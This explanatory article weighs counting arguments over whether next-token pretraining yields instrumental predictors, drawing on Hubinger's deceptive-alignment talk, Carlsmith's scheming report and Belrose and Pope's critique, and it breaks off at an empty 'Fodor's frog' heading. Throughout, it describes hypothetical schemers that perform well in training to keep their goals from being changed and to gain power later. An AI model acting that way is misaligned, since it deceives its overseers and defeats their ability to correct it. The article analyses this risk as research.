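# Counting arguments about which goals next-token prediction selects

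## Why fitting the text does not settle what a network aims at

In AI safety research, a counting argument is a forecast of what a training process will produce, based on how many of the possible results are of each kind. The version discussed here concerns large language models in the first phase of training, when they learn to predict text. According to this argument, many different goals could lead a network to predict text well, and only a small minority of them are goals of pure prediction, so training on prediction probably produces a network with some other goal. Writers on AI risk developed such arguments mainly for systems that learn from reward, so applying them to text prediction is an extension. Whether the extension works depends partly on what the training procedure measures and how much about the network's goal that measurement leaves undetermined.

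### Next-token prediction and its loss

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters, determine this computation. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion of them. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens and has a vocabulary of 128,000, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026).

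The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The chapter *Large Language Models* in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing describes the procedure. At each position in a training document, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.693 for 0.5, and about 4.6 for 0.01. The average of these penalties is the cross-entropy loss, here called the next-token prediction loss. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

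Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then lowers the loss in small steps. It takes a batch of text, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss on that batch, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. The program always feeds in the actual next token, whatever the model predicted, so during this phase the model's outputs don't affect the text that follows. This produces a base model, which developers usually then train on different data to follow instructions and match human preferences.

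Suppose a story contains the words "she poured herself a cup of", and that in text of this sort "tea" follows 75% of the time and "coffee" 25%. A model that outputs exactly these probabilities has an average loss of

0.75 × (−ln 0.75) + 0.25 × (−ln 0.25) ≈ 0.562 nats.

A model that gives tea and coffee their true frequencies, 0.75 and 0.25, has an average loss of 0.562. No model can do better on average, because the remaining loss, called the entropy of the true distribution, comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. A model that gives each word 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, and an overconfident model that gives tea 0.9 and coffee 0.1 has a loss of about 0.655. So SGD pushes a model towards the true frequencies. But the loss depends only on the output probabilities, so any internal process that arrives at 0.75 and 0.25 gets the same 0.562.

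### What the training data leave open

Training data constrain a network's behaviour only on the inputs they contain. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, illustrated this in the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* with an example he credited to Ajeya Cotra. A classifier trains on blue objects of one shape, labelled as the first class, and red objects of another shape, labelled as the second. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both classify every training example correctly. Swapping the colours makes the two rules give opposite answers on every image, and the training data contain nothing that favours either rule. Hubinger reported that the network always learns to sort by colour.

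Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment of this design in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. Colour, shape, scale and orientation each predicted the label perfectly in the training images, but the cues no longer always agreed in the test images. Across three kinds of network and ten random starting points, the networks relied on colour far more than on any other cue. In two of the three kinds, accuracy measured by any other cue fell to about a third, which is chance with three classes. When the experimenters left colour out, the networks relied mainly on scale.

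"Always" is still too strong a word for such preferences in general. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) filled handwritten digits with patterns and varied how reliably texture predicted the digit early in training. They then trained each network for one more pass on data in which texture strongly predicted the digit. On test images where digit and texture disagreed, a small network identified 63% of the digits correctly if early textures had been unreliable, but only 3% if they had been perfectly reliable. The benefit did not last in a companion experiment on photographs, where every network relied completely on texture after 48 passes through data in which texture indicated the answer.

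Inductive bias is the tendency of a training procedure to pick some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Every learning procedure has one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use the no-free-lunch theorem to explain why. If any function at all could have generated the data, no learning algorithm would beat any other on average, so an algorithm that extrapolates well must favour the kind of function found in the world.

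The same looseness exists in models of text. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" already breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training and contributes nothing to the loss. Over 20 training runs, the model still completed 43.7% of such prompts so that the counts matched. The experimenters then trained two more models with an extra term in the loss, one using helpful examples and the other using misleading ones. All three models reached the same minimal prediction loss, but they differed widely in how often they kept the counts equal.

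Rare strings contribute almost nothing to the average loss, so fitting the text barely constrains how a model handles them, even if real text is messier and few strings are strictly impossible. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this point. In their setting, a model can come arbitrarily close to the true distribution and still lack the ability to learn from examples in its prompt, although the true distribution has that ability.

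Two networks could behave identically and still work differently inside. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text for which they could compute the true probabilities, and therefore the lowest possible loss. They trained models to fill in masked words, a task closely related to next-token prediction. Models with nearly the same, almost optimal loss differed in how useful their internal representations were for other tasks. Larger models did better, and so did models that kept training after the loss stopped falling. The datasets were simplified because reaching the lowest possible loss on real text at scale would have taken too much computation.

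Vafa and colleagues trained a network that predicted planetary orbits accurately, but when they adapted it to output gravitational forces, its outputs followed a nonsensical law. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that what such a network computes depends on how much of the past trajectory it is given. With two past positions, they could read the gravitational force off its internal activity almost perfectly. With a hundred, they found the parameters of an ellipse instead and could recover the force much less precisely. The longer history also gave more accurate predictions, but predicting an orbit well evidently does not require one particular method.

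We can describe the possibilities in function space or in parameter space. Function space is the set of input-output mappings, so two networks that behave identically on every input count once. Parameter space is the set of all settings of a network's weights, and many settings can give the same function. A prior assigns probabilities to the possibilities before any data come in, and we can get one for a network by drawing its weights at random.

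Experiments can partly answer how much the selection depends on chance. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models trained from different random starting points. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike in their next-token predictions, while the smaller ones never recovered their earlier agreement. But even two models that agreed perfectly in their predictions could compute them differently.

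### Objectives inside a network

None of these experiments involved goals. A network can follow a rule such as sorting by colour without trying to bring anything about. The counting argument also depends on the idea that training can produce a network with an objective. A network's objective is whatever its internal computation selects its outputs to achieve, and a network may not have one.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave this idea its standard form. It defines a mesa-optimizer as a trained network that itself searches for outputs that score well on some criterion. That criterion is the mesa-objective, and the one the training procedure uses is the base objective. The two objectives can differ; for example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to head for red things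 instead.

For language models, the important distinction is between prediction goals and world-outcome goals. A model satisfies a prediction goal by giving accurate probabilities for the next token. A world-outcome goal is about how the world turns out beyond the accuracy of the current prediction, such as whether there are many paperclips or whether a certain company prospers.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that a network with a world-outcome goal has two options. It can pursue the goal directly in its outputs, which makes its predictions worse, or it can predict well because doing so serves the goal, typically by letting it persist through training. A network that does the latter is an instrumental predictor. In the cup of tea example, it outputs 0.75 and 0.25 and scores 0.562 nats, just as a network with a prediction goal does. The instrumental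 predictor outputs those numbers because it has inferred that a worse answer would lead SGD to change its weights, and perhaps its objective too, while the other network outputs them because they are accurate.

### Nine candidate structures

A network may have neither kind of goal. Hubinger and colleagues list nine things a language model might be doing internally. The last column of the table shows how the definitions above apply to each one.

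| Internal structure | How it arrives at its probabilities | Kept by the authors? | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent minimizing its cross-entropy loss | Picks the output with the lowest expected loss, given what it infers about the training set | Yes | Prediction goal |
| Agent maximizing long-run predictive accuracy | Picks a policy that maximizes accuracy over many predictions, even at the expense of some | Yes | World-outcome goal (disputable) |
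| Deceptive agent trying to gain power | Picks whatever output best serves its further aim | Yes | World-outcome goal |
| General inductor | Weighs a very wide range of hypotheses about what process generates the data | Yes | Prediction goal, if any |
| Predictive model of the world | Models the world and the physical process by which parts of it become training text | Yes | Prediction goal, if any |
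| Loose collection of heuristics | Combines many separate rules of thumb | No | None |
| Generative model of token transitions | Models which tokens tend to follow which | No | None |
| Simulator with a repertoire of humans | Picks a person and imitates them | No | None of its own |
| Proxy-aligned agent | Picks outputs that do well on a stand-in such as grammatical correctness | No | The stand-in |

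The authors discard four of the nine because they want only structures that scale, meaning ones that could belong to a model good enough at prediction to handle other cognitive tasks at or above human level. They think a loose collection of heuristics fails because it should take some optimization to predict agents such as humans. They reject the simulator because what a person writes depends on their surroundings, so a model of the person without the rest of the world cannot predict what comes next. They give the same reason for dropping the model of token transitions, but it is less convincing there, since any accurate language model is a model of token transitions if you look only at its outputs. The proxy-aligned agent may well appear early in training, but the authors expect further training to close the gap between the agent's proxy goal and actual prediction, which they regard as a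 simple task.

The case against heuristics is the most open to dispute. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 training snapshots of models with up to 12 billion parameters. Three simple quantities accounted for up to 98% of the variance in the models' word-level behaviour: how common a word is, how often it follows the words just before it, and how close it is in meaning to the context. Vafa and colleagues likewise concluded that their orbit model behaved like a bundle of task-specific heuristics. Neither result refutes the case against heuristics for much more capable models. A statistical summary of outputs does not identify the mechanism behind them, and the small share of variance left unexplained may contain much of what makes a model capable. But the results do make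 it hard to assume that a network which predicts well has any objective. Hubinger and colleagues themselves allow that some versions of the heuristics hypothesis remain plausible.

Of the five structures that Hubinger and colleagues keep, the deceptive agent plainly has a world-outcome goal, and they regard it as the only one whose goal is not some sort of prediction. On the definition used here, the agent that maximizes long-run accuracy also has a world-outcome goal, because it cares how well its future predictions turn out and might give a poor answer now to make later questions easier. In pretraining, a poor answer would gain it nothing within a document, because the actual token goes into the context whatever the agent outputs. It would do better to predict accurately and wait for a situation in which its outputs have effects. Hubinger and colleagues largely concede this, describing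 the long-run agent as mostly a sub-class of the deceptive one.

The remaining three have no preferences about how the world turns out, but they could still behave differently from one another after training. For instance, the agent that minimizes its loss keeps predicting what the training set would contain, even when it is in use and there is no training set.

The five surviving rows are not necessarily equally likely, and some cover more goals than others. The row for the deceptive agent leaves the objective open. Paperclips are the example given, but any aim that the network could advance by getting through training would fit just as well, whereas the row for the agent that minimizes its loss covers little besides that one aim. The counting argument starts from this difference.

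## The counting argument, step by step

### Hubinger's count

Hubinger made the argument in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* with an analogy he credited to Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher. Suppose the Christian God wants humans who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, so he studies it closely and obeys. Blaise Pascal would rather work on mathematics, but he follows the Bible exactly because he thinks he may go to hell if he disobeys. All three behave the same way for different reasons.

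A neural network could do well in training for similar reasons. Hubinger calls a network internally aligned if its weights directly encode the objective that the developers are training it for. A corrigibly aligned network instead has a pointer to that objective. It aims at whatever the developers want, and has to work out what that is from its knowledge of the world. He compares it to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother. A deceptively aligned network has some long-term goal of its own and performs well so that training won't change that goal. Hubinger assumes training so varied and demanding that a network can do well only if it fully understands what the developers want. Under that assumption, all three kinds behave perfectly in training, so we can't tell from their behaviour which kind we have.

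He then counts them. There is one Christ, because there is only one way to want exactly what God wants. There are several Luthers, because there are different ways of pointing to the Bible, such as pointing to either of two identical copies. There are far more Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything, provided he cares about it over the long term and expects punishment if he disobeys.

Hubinger uses these numbers as a first estimate of simplicity, which he measures in bits. Each bit cuts a set of possibilities in half, so ten bits narrow the space of possible networks to a class that makes up one part in 1,024 of it. A larger class can be specified with fewer bits, so the Pascals should take the fewest.

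Hubinger then gives a variant that compares the simplest objective of each kind instead of counting whole classes. He imagines that a network consists of a model of the world, a procedure for finding good actions and an objective. All three kinds of network need about the same world model and procedure, so he compares only their objectives. The internally aligned network has to encode the whole training objective, and the corrigibly aligned one needs an adequate pointer to it. The deceptively aligned network needs only a simple long-term goal, such as getting gold coins. Hubinger presents this as essentially the same counting argument, but the two versions can give different results. If a training procedure is strongly biased toward simple objectives, one very simple goal can outweigh a million complicated ones, and then the number of goals in a class hardly matters.

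The counting argument also applies to only one of the talk's two pictures of training. In what Hubinger calls low path dependence, repeated training runs end in essentially the same solution whatever happens along the way, so it makes sense to compare finished networks. In the high path dependence picture, early events shape the result, and his argument for deception doesn't use counting. He thinks that once a network understands the training process, SGD can improve its performance quickly by turning its half-formed goals into long-term ones. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

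### Carlsmith's strict and hazy versions

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) separated two conclusions one might draw from such a count. The report compares schemers, models that perform well in training in order to gain power later, with three other kinds of model that would also perform well.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within an episode, which is roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to perform. One kind of model values collecting those coins. Another values something so closely tied to the coins that pursuing it also collects them, and a third values the reward itself. Each of these models needs a fairly specific goal. A schemer, in Carlsmith's examples, could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, since any of these could give it a reason to do well now and gain power later. So among the possible models that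 do well, more are schemers than non-schemers, and other things equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

Carlsmith points out that the counting argument about schemers is more careful than some others. It covers only models that already get high reward, so it allows for whatever selection the reward provides, and its premise is that most of those models are schemers. A plainly bad counting argument ignores selection. In an example Carlsmith takes from Ben Garfinkel, most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but it doesn't follow that cars are hard to build, because nobody builds them by arranging parts at random.

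Carlsmith calls the step from "most of these models are schemers" to "SGD probably selects a schemer" the strict counting argument, and he doesn't know how to make sense of it. The step would work if SGD were equally likely to select each model. But that is a substantive claim about SGD, and schemers differ from other models in ways that might affect how easily SGD finds them. We could instead accept that SGD probably favours some models, and assign equal probabilities because we don't know which ones. This applies the indifference principle, which gives possibilities equal probability when we know nothing that favours any of them.

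To apply indifference, we have to choose which options to treat as equally likely, and that choice can change the answer. Carlsmith imagines guessing where Bob went for dinner without knowing what food he likes. If Bob's area has only Chinese and Mexican restaurants, with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, the probability that he ate Chinese food is 10/11 if each restaurant is equally likely, but 1/2 if each cuisine is. Carlsmith is tempted to treat the cuisines as equally likely, because if Bob generally prefers Mexican food, he would choose it however many Chinese restaurants there were. But Carlsmith thinks the number of restaurants has some relevance, since a larger number probably includes some unusually good ones.

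The same choice arises for language models. Five of the nine internal structures that Hubinger and colleagues considered passed their test of scaling. If we assign equal odds to each of those five, the deceptive agent has a probability of one in five, but if we assign equal odds to each possible goal, it is nearly certain. We can't decide between these assignments from ignorance alone.

Carlsmith's other reason for caution is that SGD is a powerful selector, so a huge ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals need not prevent it from finding a non-schemer. In his invented example, there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, so a random choice would almost never produce a non-schemer. But if each step of gradient descent can cut the space of goals at least in half, 100 steps provide enough selection to overcome those odds. SGD would then favor a non-schemer if having one were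 worth as much as 100 extra steps of training. Carlsmith understands, from an informal conversation, that training a model with over a trillion parameters might take more than a million steps.

It doesn't show that SGD would use those steps to get rid of schemers. If a schemer and a non-schemer produce the same outputs in training, the gradient of the loss doesn't push SGD from one toward the other. Something has to make the schemer worse, and Carlsmith's main candidate is the extra reasoning it needs to work out that good performance serves its goal.

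The argument that persuades Carlsmith is one he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and still get high reward, at least if scheming is a good strategy for pursuing long-term goals. The possibility should therefore get substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training won't select a schemer. The number of goals still matters here, because scheming would serve a great many of them. By contrast, Carlsmith says he wouldn't give significant weight to the possibility of a model that performs well because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, which is a single odd motive, even if he had no story about why training would rule it out.

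Carlsmith prefers this version because it doesn't require SGD to be equally likely to select every individual model. But the argument doesn't specify how much weight is "substantial", which could mean 5% or 50%. He calls the argument unprincipled and informal, and he worries that scheming may seem plausible to him only because the people around him take it seriously. Critics object that either version would equally predict that networks memorize their training data and never generalize.

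### The premises for pretraining

Both writers had in mind systems trained to do what their developers want. To apply the argument to pretraining, we have to replace that target with accurate prediction. Hubinger and colleagues make the translation. An internally aligned predictor has the prediction goal written into its weights, and a corrigibly aligned predictor has a pointer to it. A deceptively aligned predictor is an instrumental predictor. Put as numbered premises, the argument for pretraining is:

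1. The network that comes out of pretraining has an objective.
2. Almost any long-term world-outcome goal would lead a network to predict text well during training.
3. Long-term world-outcome goals are far more numerous than prediction goals.
4. The more goals a class contains, the more prior probability it has, roughly in proportion.
5. Pretraining selects among networks that predict well in line with those probabilities.

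Therefore, pretraining probably produces an instrumental predictor.

The first premise excludes any network that predicts without pursuing a goal, such as a loose collection of heuristics. Carlsmith explicitly makes a similar restriction, giving his main estimate for models that are coherently goal-directed.

Hubinger's talk supports the second premise with the idea that a goal stops affecting performance once it is long-term. A network that understands the training process will do equally well whether it cares about gold coins, stamps or paperclips, because all three goals lead to the same behaviour in training. The goal has to be long-term because a network that cares only about the next few moments has nothing to gain by waiting. The network must also know that it is in training and expect good predictions now to help it later. Carlsmith treats this last requirement as a condition, and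 he isn't confident that it holds. Training might keep changing a schemer's goals even when the schemer performs well, in which case good performance wouldn't protect them.

There are many prediction goals, which makes the third premise less obvious than it looks when we compare a single aim of predicting text with paperclips, stamps and everything else one might want. A network might aim to predict what appears on a particular set of websites between 2015 and 2022, or what the training set would contain if there were one. Hubinger and colleagues point out that there are many ways to get from beliefs about the world to expected text, and that a predictor has to settle on one of them to deal with unfamiliar situations. These all give the same predictions on the training data but differ elsewhere. The analogy therefore has many Christs rather than one, and the premise has to be that there are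 still many more Pascals.

Carlsmith doubts the fourth and fifth premises of the strict argument. His hazy argument drops them and relies only on the lack of a good reason to think that training disfavours instrumental predictors. This weakens the conclusion from "probably" to "possibly, and with enough probability to worry about".

In a footnote, Carlsmith describes a related argument by Mark Xu that counts aims within a model. Xu suggests that a powerful model will pursue many things, most of them as means to something else, so for any given objective, most models that pursue it do so as a means. Applied to pretraining, this would imply that most networks that pursue accurate prediction pursue it as a means to something else. But the inference fails for some objectives even if it holds on average. Most of what people do in a day is a means to something else, but most people who listen to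 music do it because they like music. Whether most networks that pursue prediction do so for its own sake depends on how training produces them.

### The general form

We can write the whole argument as one application of Bayes' theorem. Let π(g) be the prior weight of a goal g, meaning the probability of getting a network with that goal before any text comes in. Let ℓ(g) be the chance that a network with that goal reaches low loss. For any class of goals C,

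P(C | low loss) = [sum of π(g) × ℓ(g) over the goals in C] ÷ [sum of π(g) × ℓ(g) over all possibilities].

The bottom sum includes an entry for networks with no goal. Since the bottom sum is the same for every class, the probability of a class is proportional to the top sum. A network with random weights almost certainly has no goal, so the prior weights of goals are tiny, but only their relative sizes matter once we divide.

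The premise that the network has an objective removes the entry for goalless networks. This is a large assumption, because that entry might otherwise make up most of the sum in the denominator. The premise that almost any long-term goal leads to good prediction makes ℓ(g) about the same for nearly all world-outcome goals as for prediction goals. The premise about numbers concerns how many terms each class contributes to the sum. The premise that number translates into probability makes the prior weights π(g) roughly equal, or at least equal on average in the two classes. The formula describes an ideal procedure that draws networks from the prior and keeps the ones with low loss, so the argument also needs the fifth premise, that real training with SGD gives about the same probabilities.

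It helps to compare the two classes directly. Let N be the number of goals in a class and m the average of π(g) × ℓ(g) over those goals. The odds of a world-outcome goal against a prediction goal are then

(N for world-outcome goals ÷ N for prediction goals) × (m for world-outcome goals ÷ m for prediction goals).

Counting gives us the first ratio but no information about the second. In Carlsmith's example, there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every goal that isn't, so the first ratio is 2^100, and a second ratio of 1/2^100 would make the odds even. Hubinger expresses such odds in bits. He thinks we are "some number of bits underwater" and that it matters a great deal whether the number is 10 or 10,000, but he doesn't claim to know which it is.

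If there are infinitely many goals of both kinds, the first ratio has no definite value. Carlsmith acknowledges this and says he uses "count" loosely for a measure, a rule that assigns weight to each region of a space of possibilities. A network on a real computer has finitely many possible settings of its weights, so a literal count is possible there. But this counts settings rather than goals, and a goal that is easy to name may correspond to very few settings. Once we use a measure, the number of goals and their prior weights are no longer separate quantities, so the third and fourth premises merge into one claim about how much weight each class of goals has.

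Carlsmith also distinguishes two ways a property such as simplicity could help a network. A simple goal might free up parameters that the network can use to perform better, which would raise ℓ(g), or SGD might favour simple goals regardless of performance, which would raise π(g). Hubinger suggested to Carlsmith that these are two perspectives on the same question, and the formula partly supports this, because only the product of ℓ(g) and π(g) matters. Carlsmith replied that we may still do better to focus on one of them. If someone is trying very hard to buy the cheapest house, and also has other tastes that we don't understand, we should predict the purchase from the prices. Similarly, if networks with different goals differ even slightly in how well they predict, and training selects hard for prediction, those differences could matter more than anything we can guess about the prior.

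### Who applies the argument to what

Carlsmith's best-known number is his estimate of about 25% for scheming. It applies to a coherently goal-directed model, somewhat better than humans, that knows it is in training. He assumes pretraining followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a model's outputs provide the reward, on varied, long real-world tasks. His definitions could also cover next-token prediction, because he says in a footnote that he uses "reward" loosely for any feedback signal that updates the model. But the 25% estimate does not apply to a base model, because it assumes that the model has goals, and a base model has had none of the training on long tasks that might give it long-term ones.

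Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from a similar observation in the online resources for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They ask why an AI would pursue anything except the aims its developers trained it for, and answer that "there are many ways to perform well in training". They say an AI that has learned to paint a barn red might like moving its arm smoothly, seeing bright colours or getting approving looks, and most likely has a mixture of such preferences. They apply this reasoning to the real-world case of AI that companies train to be friendly and helpful.

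This argument assumes less than Hubinger's or Carlsmith's. An AI that likes bright colours will paint the barn even if it doesn't know it is in training and has no plan for later. But the argument shows only that the AI may behave differently once it is smarter or its surroundings change, not that it is deceiving anyone. For a base model, the equivalent would be the proxy-aligned agent that cares about grammatical correctness, and further training should correct that goal. The barn painter is therefore a poor model for instrumental predictors, whose goals are supposed to survive because they don't interfere with prediction.

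In the critical essay *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges reads Yudkowsky's whole position as a counting argument over possible minds. Gyges quotes a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky considers all minds that one could specify in a trillion bits, and argues that this gives any claim of the form "some mind has this property" an enormous number of chances to be true. On its own, that passage is about which minds are possible and doesn't assume that anyone draws them at random. Gyges has a stronger case with another quotation, that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Taken literally, that covers pretraining too. Gyges replies that developers search outwards from human data and existing systems, so we learn little from the size of the whole space. This is a good reply to an argument about all possible minds, but it has less force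 against Hubinger and Carlsmith, who count only networks that have already done well in training. They still need to explain which of those networks the search tends to reach.

Some recent work on pretraining comes close to this argument without counting goals. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shape what models learn, cites earlier research that the likelihood of deceptive alignment depends on the inductive biases of pretraining and later safety training. The paper also argues that training might settle on a simpler and worse solution even if aligned behaviour were the only way to reach the lowest possible loss. This concern doesn't require different goals to achieve equally low loss. Anthropic's 2026 post on its persona selection model describes a possibility much closer to an instrumental predictor. On that model, later training refines a character called the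 Assistant, whose traits explain most of what users see. The post contrasts different views of how complete this explanation is. According to the "masked shoggoth" view, the underlying language model has agency of its own beyond producing plausible text, and plays the Assistant only as a means to its own ends. The post presents this as a possibility, and counting goals would be one way to argue that it is likely.

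Hubinger's talk supplies most of the parts for the pretraining version, but he thinks that version's conclusion is probably false. In the talk he guessed, without much confidence, that future pretrained language models wouldn't be deceptive, mainly because their objective is so simple. Hubinger and colleagues developed this reason in 2023, arguing that human preferences are complicated even for a network that already knows a great deal about the world, so a deceptive network could save many bits by having a simpler goal. A simpler goal would save much less when the target is prediction, because most of the difficulty of prediction lies in modelling the world, which every good predictor has to do anyway. They thought fine-tuning with human feedback could bring the problem back by replacing prediction with a more complicated target.

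In a later post, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger puts the chance that pretraining itself creates a coherent misaligned model at 1–5%, down from 5–10%. He thinks experience with much larger models has borne out the 2023 argument, though he allows that the pattern could still break. The absence of any known case is informative because Hubinger had said in his talk that tests that tempt a model to misbehave should expose some early deceptive models, before models became good enough at recognizing such tests. Accurate prediction can't be the evidence, since an instrumental predictor would predict accurately too.

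## Whether goals are separate parts that can be counted

The first premise of the pretraining argument is that the network has an objective. To count the objectives it might have, we also need to assume that one objective could replace another while the rest of the network stayed much the same. Otherwise, we can't count possible networks by counting possible objectives.

### The goal slot

Carlsmith describes this assumption as dividing a mind into two parts. A "goal slot" holds the system's goal, and a goal-achieving engine, which includes the system's knowledge of the world and its ability to plan, pursues whatever goal is in the slot. If we replaced paperclips with staples in the slot, the same engine would start producing staples without relearning anything. Carlsmith calls a system like this cleanly goal-directed. In a messily goal-directed system, the apparent goal comes from a mix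 of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, and it is hard to separate the system's goals from its skills.

The counting argument assumes that a goal is a separate part of the network, which could be swapped while the rest stayed the same. Hubinger's comparison of objectives holds the rest of the network roughly fixed. The premise that almost any long-term goal leads to good prediction also depends on a shared reasoning process, which would lead from any of those goals to the conclusion that the model should predict well for now. If each goal instead needed its own habits and skills, we would have to ask whether training could produce each goal together with them, and we would learn little from counting the possible goals.

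In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a 2024 essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope on the AI Optimists blog, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a system with an explicit slot for its goal. Its specification reads "the goal is" and then stops, so the system takes as its goal whatever stray bits come next in its memory. Those bits could spell "aardvark", "abacus" or almost anything else, and helpfulness is just one entry on a very long list. But the list is long only because this system treats any string in that slot as a goal, so this way of counting goals doesn't apply to a network without such a slot.

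*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares this kind of reasoning to judging areas from a Mercator map, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. Describing a complicated mind by its goals alone also flattens it and can distort the proportions. A commenter defended the count with the example of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a rational agent that does have a separate place for its values. If we filled that place at random, the commenter would bet 999,999 to 1 against getting an agent that wants to build cat-girls. The post's author broadly agreed about AIXI but replied that it is only one of many frameworks for thinking about intelligent networks.

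### Goals as summaries of behaviour

Belrose and Pope don't expect training to produce a goal slot. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that talk about goals is a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. They reject what they call goal realism, the view that goals are fundamental and explain behaviour. In their account, a network learns many rules of thumb that apply in different situations, and people may then find it convenient to describe the result as pursuing a goal.

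Whether goals explain behaviour or only summarize it matters because of how the philosopher Michael Huemer proposes to defend the indifference principle. He would apply the principle only to things that explain, and never directly to what they explain. If goals explain behaviour, his rule lets us count goals without also counting behaviours. That would help the counting argument, because counting behaviours leads to the false prediction that networks never generalize. The argument loses this defence if goals only summarize behaviour. Belrose later explained that the argument against goal realism was a fallback for readers who still accept some form of indifference. She also said that she and Pope hadn't meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals.

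Their main philosophical argument is that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in some possible situation, which suggests that behaviour is more basic than goals. They admit that this isn't conclusive, since a reductionist could identify goals with brain states instead. The argument also preserves the distinction that matters for pretraining. An instrumental predictor and a network with a prediction goal give the same outputs in training, but they would act differently if the instrumental predictor ever got a safe chance to pursue its goal. A goal reductionist can therefore still ask which of them pretraining produces, but the question becomes one about behaviour outside training. Answering it by counting would require counting input-output functions instead of goals.

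### What a general-purpose engine costs

*Orthogonality is expensive*, by Beren Millidge, argues that keeping goals separate from the rest of a system takes a lot of computation. A planner with a separate world model, search procedure and reward function can switch to a new reward function without any other change, but it has to plan afresh at every step. Engineers therefore often train a network to go straight from a situation to an action. This takes much less computation, but what the network learns for one reward function may be very bad for another. Some systems, such as the original deep Q-learning agents, go further and learn only the facts about the world that help them get the reward they are trained on.

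A system that can pursue any goal has to store information that its current goal doesn't need, and it can't take shortcuts that work for only one goal. Millidge therefore treats full separation between the goal and the rest of the system as one end of a scale, with humans and current networks at various points along it. Belrose and Pope conclude that we shouldn't expect SGD to produce a network that stores its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it.

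The argument that a system must learn more to be able to pursue many goals is weaker for text prediction than for a single game. Text covers so many subjects that a good predictor has to learn a lot about the world anyway, including how people pursue all kinds of goals. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* observed that foundation models, which learn from very broad data, are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given that data.

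But those goals belong to the people in the text, and they change when the text changes. Given the record of a chess game, a base model continues with moves that help the player win, and given a begging letter, it continues with sentences that might bring in money. The counting argument needs a further slot, holding a goal that explains why the network predicts accurately and that stays the same whatever the text is. A network can learn all about other people's goals without having such a slot.

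Critics also replied that a system can develop separate parts even if nobody trains them separately. Evolution selected whole animals, yet they are highly modular. This is a fair objection to any claim that training could never produce a goal slot, but Millidge's argument is only about what we should expect by default.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* provides a little direct evidence. The experimenters looked for information about goals inside a small agent trained by reinforcement learning, and tried to change it so that the agent would pursue something else. They found goal-specific reflexes that they could partly redirect, but no long-range reasoning that they could direct at a new goal. This result from a toy agent can't settle what a large language model contains, but it suggests that a network's behaviour can depend on a goal without a general-purpose mechanism for pursuing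 goals.

### The hospital planner

Even if a network contains something that looks like a goal, that part may be a poor guide to what the network does. Belrose and Pope give the example of a hospital system that plans operations. A language model generates several possible plans, a classifier estimates how likely each one is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

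We could say that this system has the inner objective of avoiding lawsuits, but the language model generates the plans and the classifier only chooses among them. If the language model generates just one plan, the system will do the same thing whatever the classifier measures. If it generates an enormous number, Belrose and Pope expect the system to find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to blackmail the administrators or hack its own server. The classifier learned from past medical plans, so plans like those wouldn't get the most extreme scores.

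The number of possible behaviours can therefore be smaller than the number of possible inner objectives. The example is less convincing as a case against scheming. The classifier rates plans by simple features that were associated with safe operations in the past, whereas an instrumental predictor would have to work out the consequences of its outputs, including how SGD would change its weights. Belrose and Pope accept that real inner optimizers would be more complicated than their planner, but they think the basic dynamics would be similar, with an internal score selecting among internal computations. The dynamics may differ if the score depends on an accurate model of the future.

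### Fodor's frog

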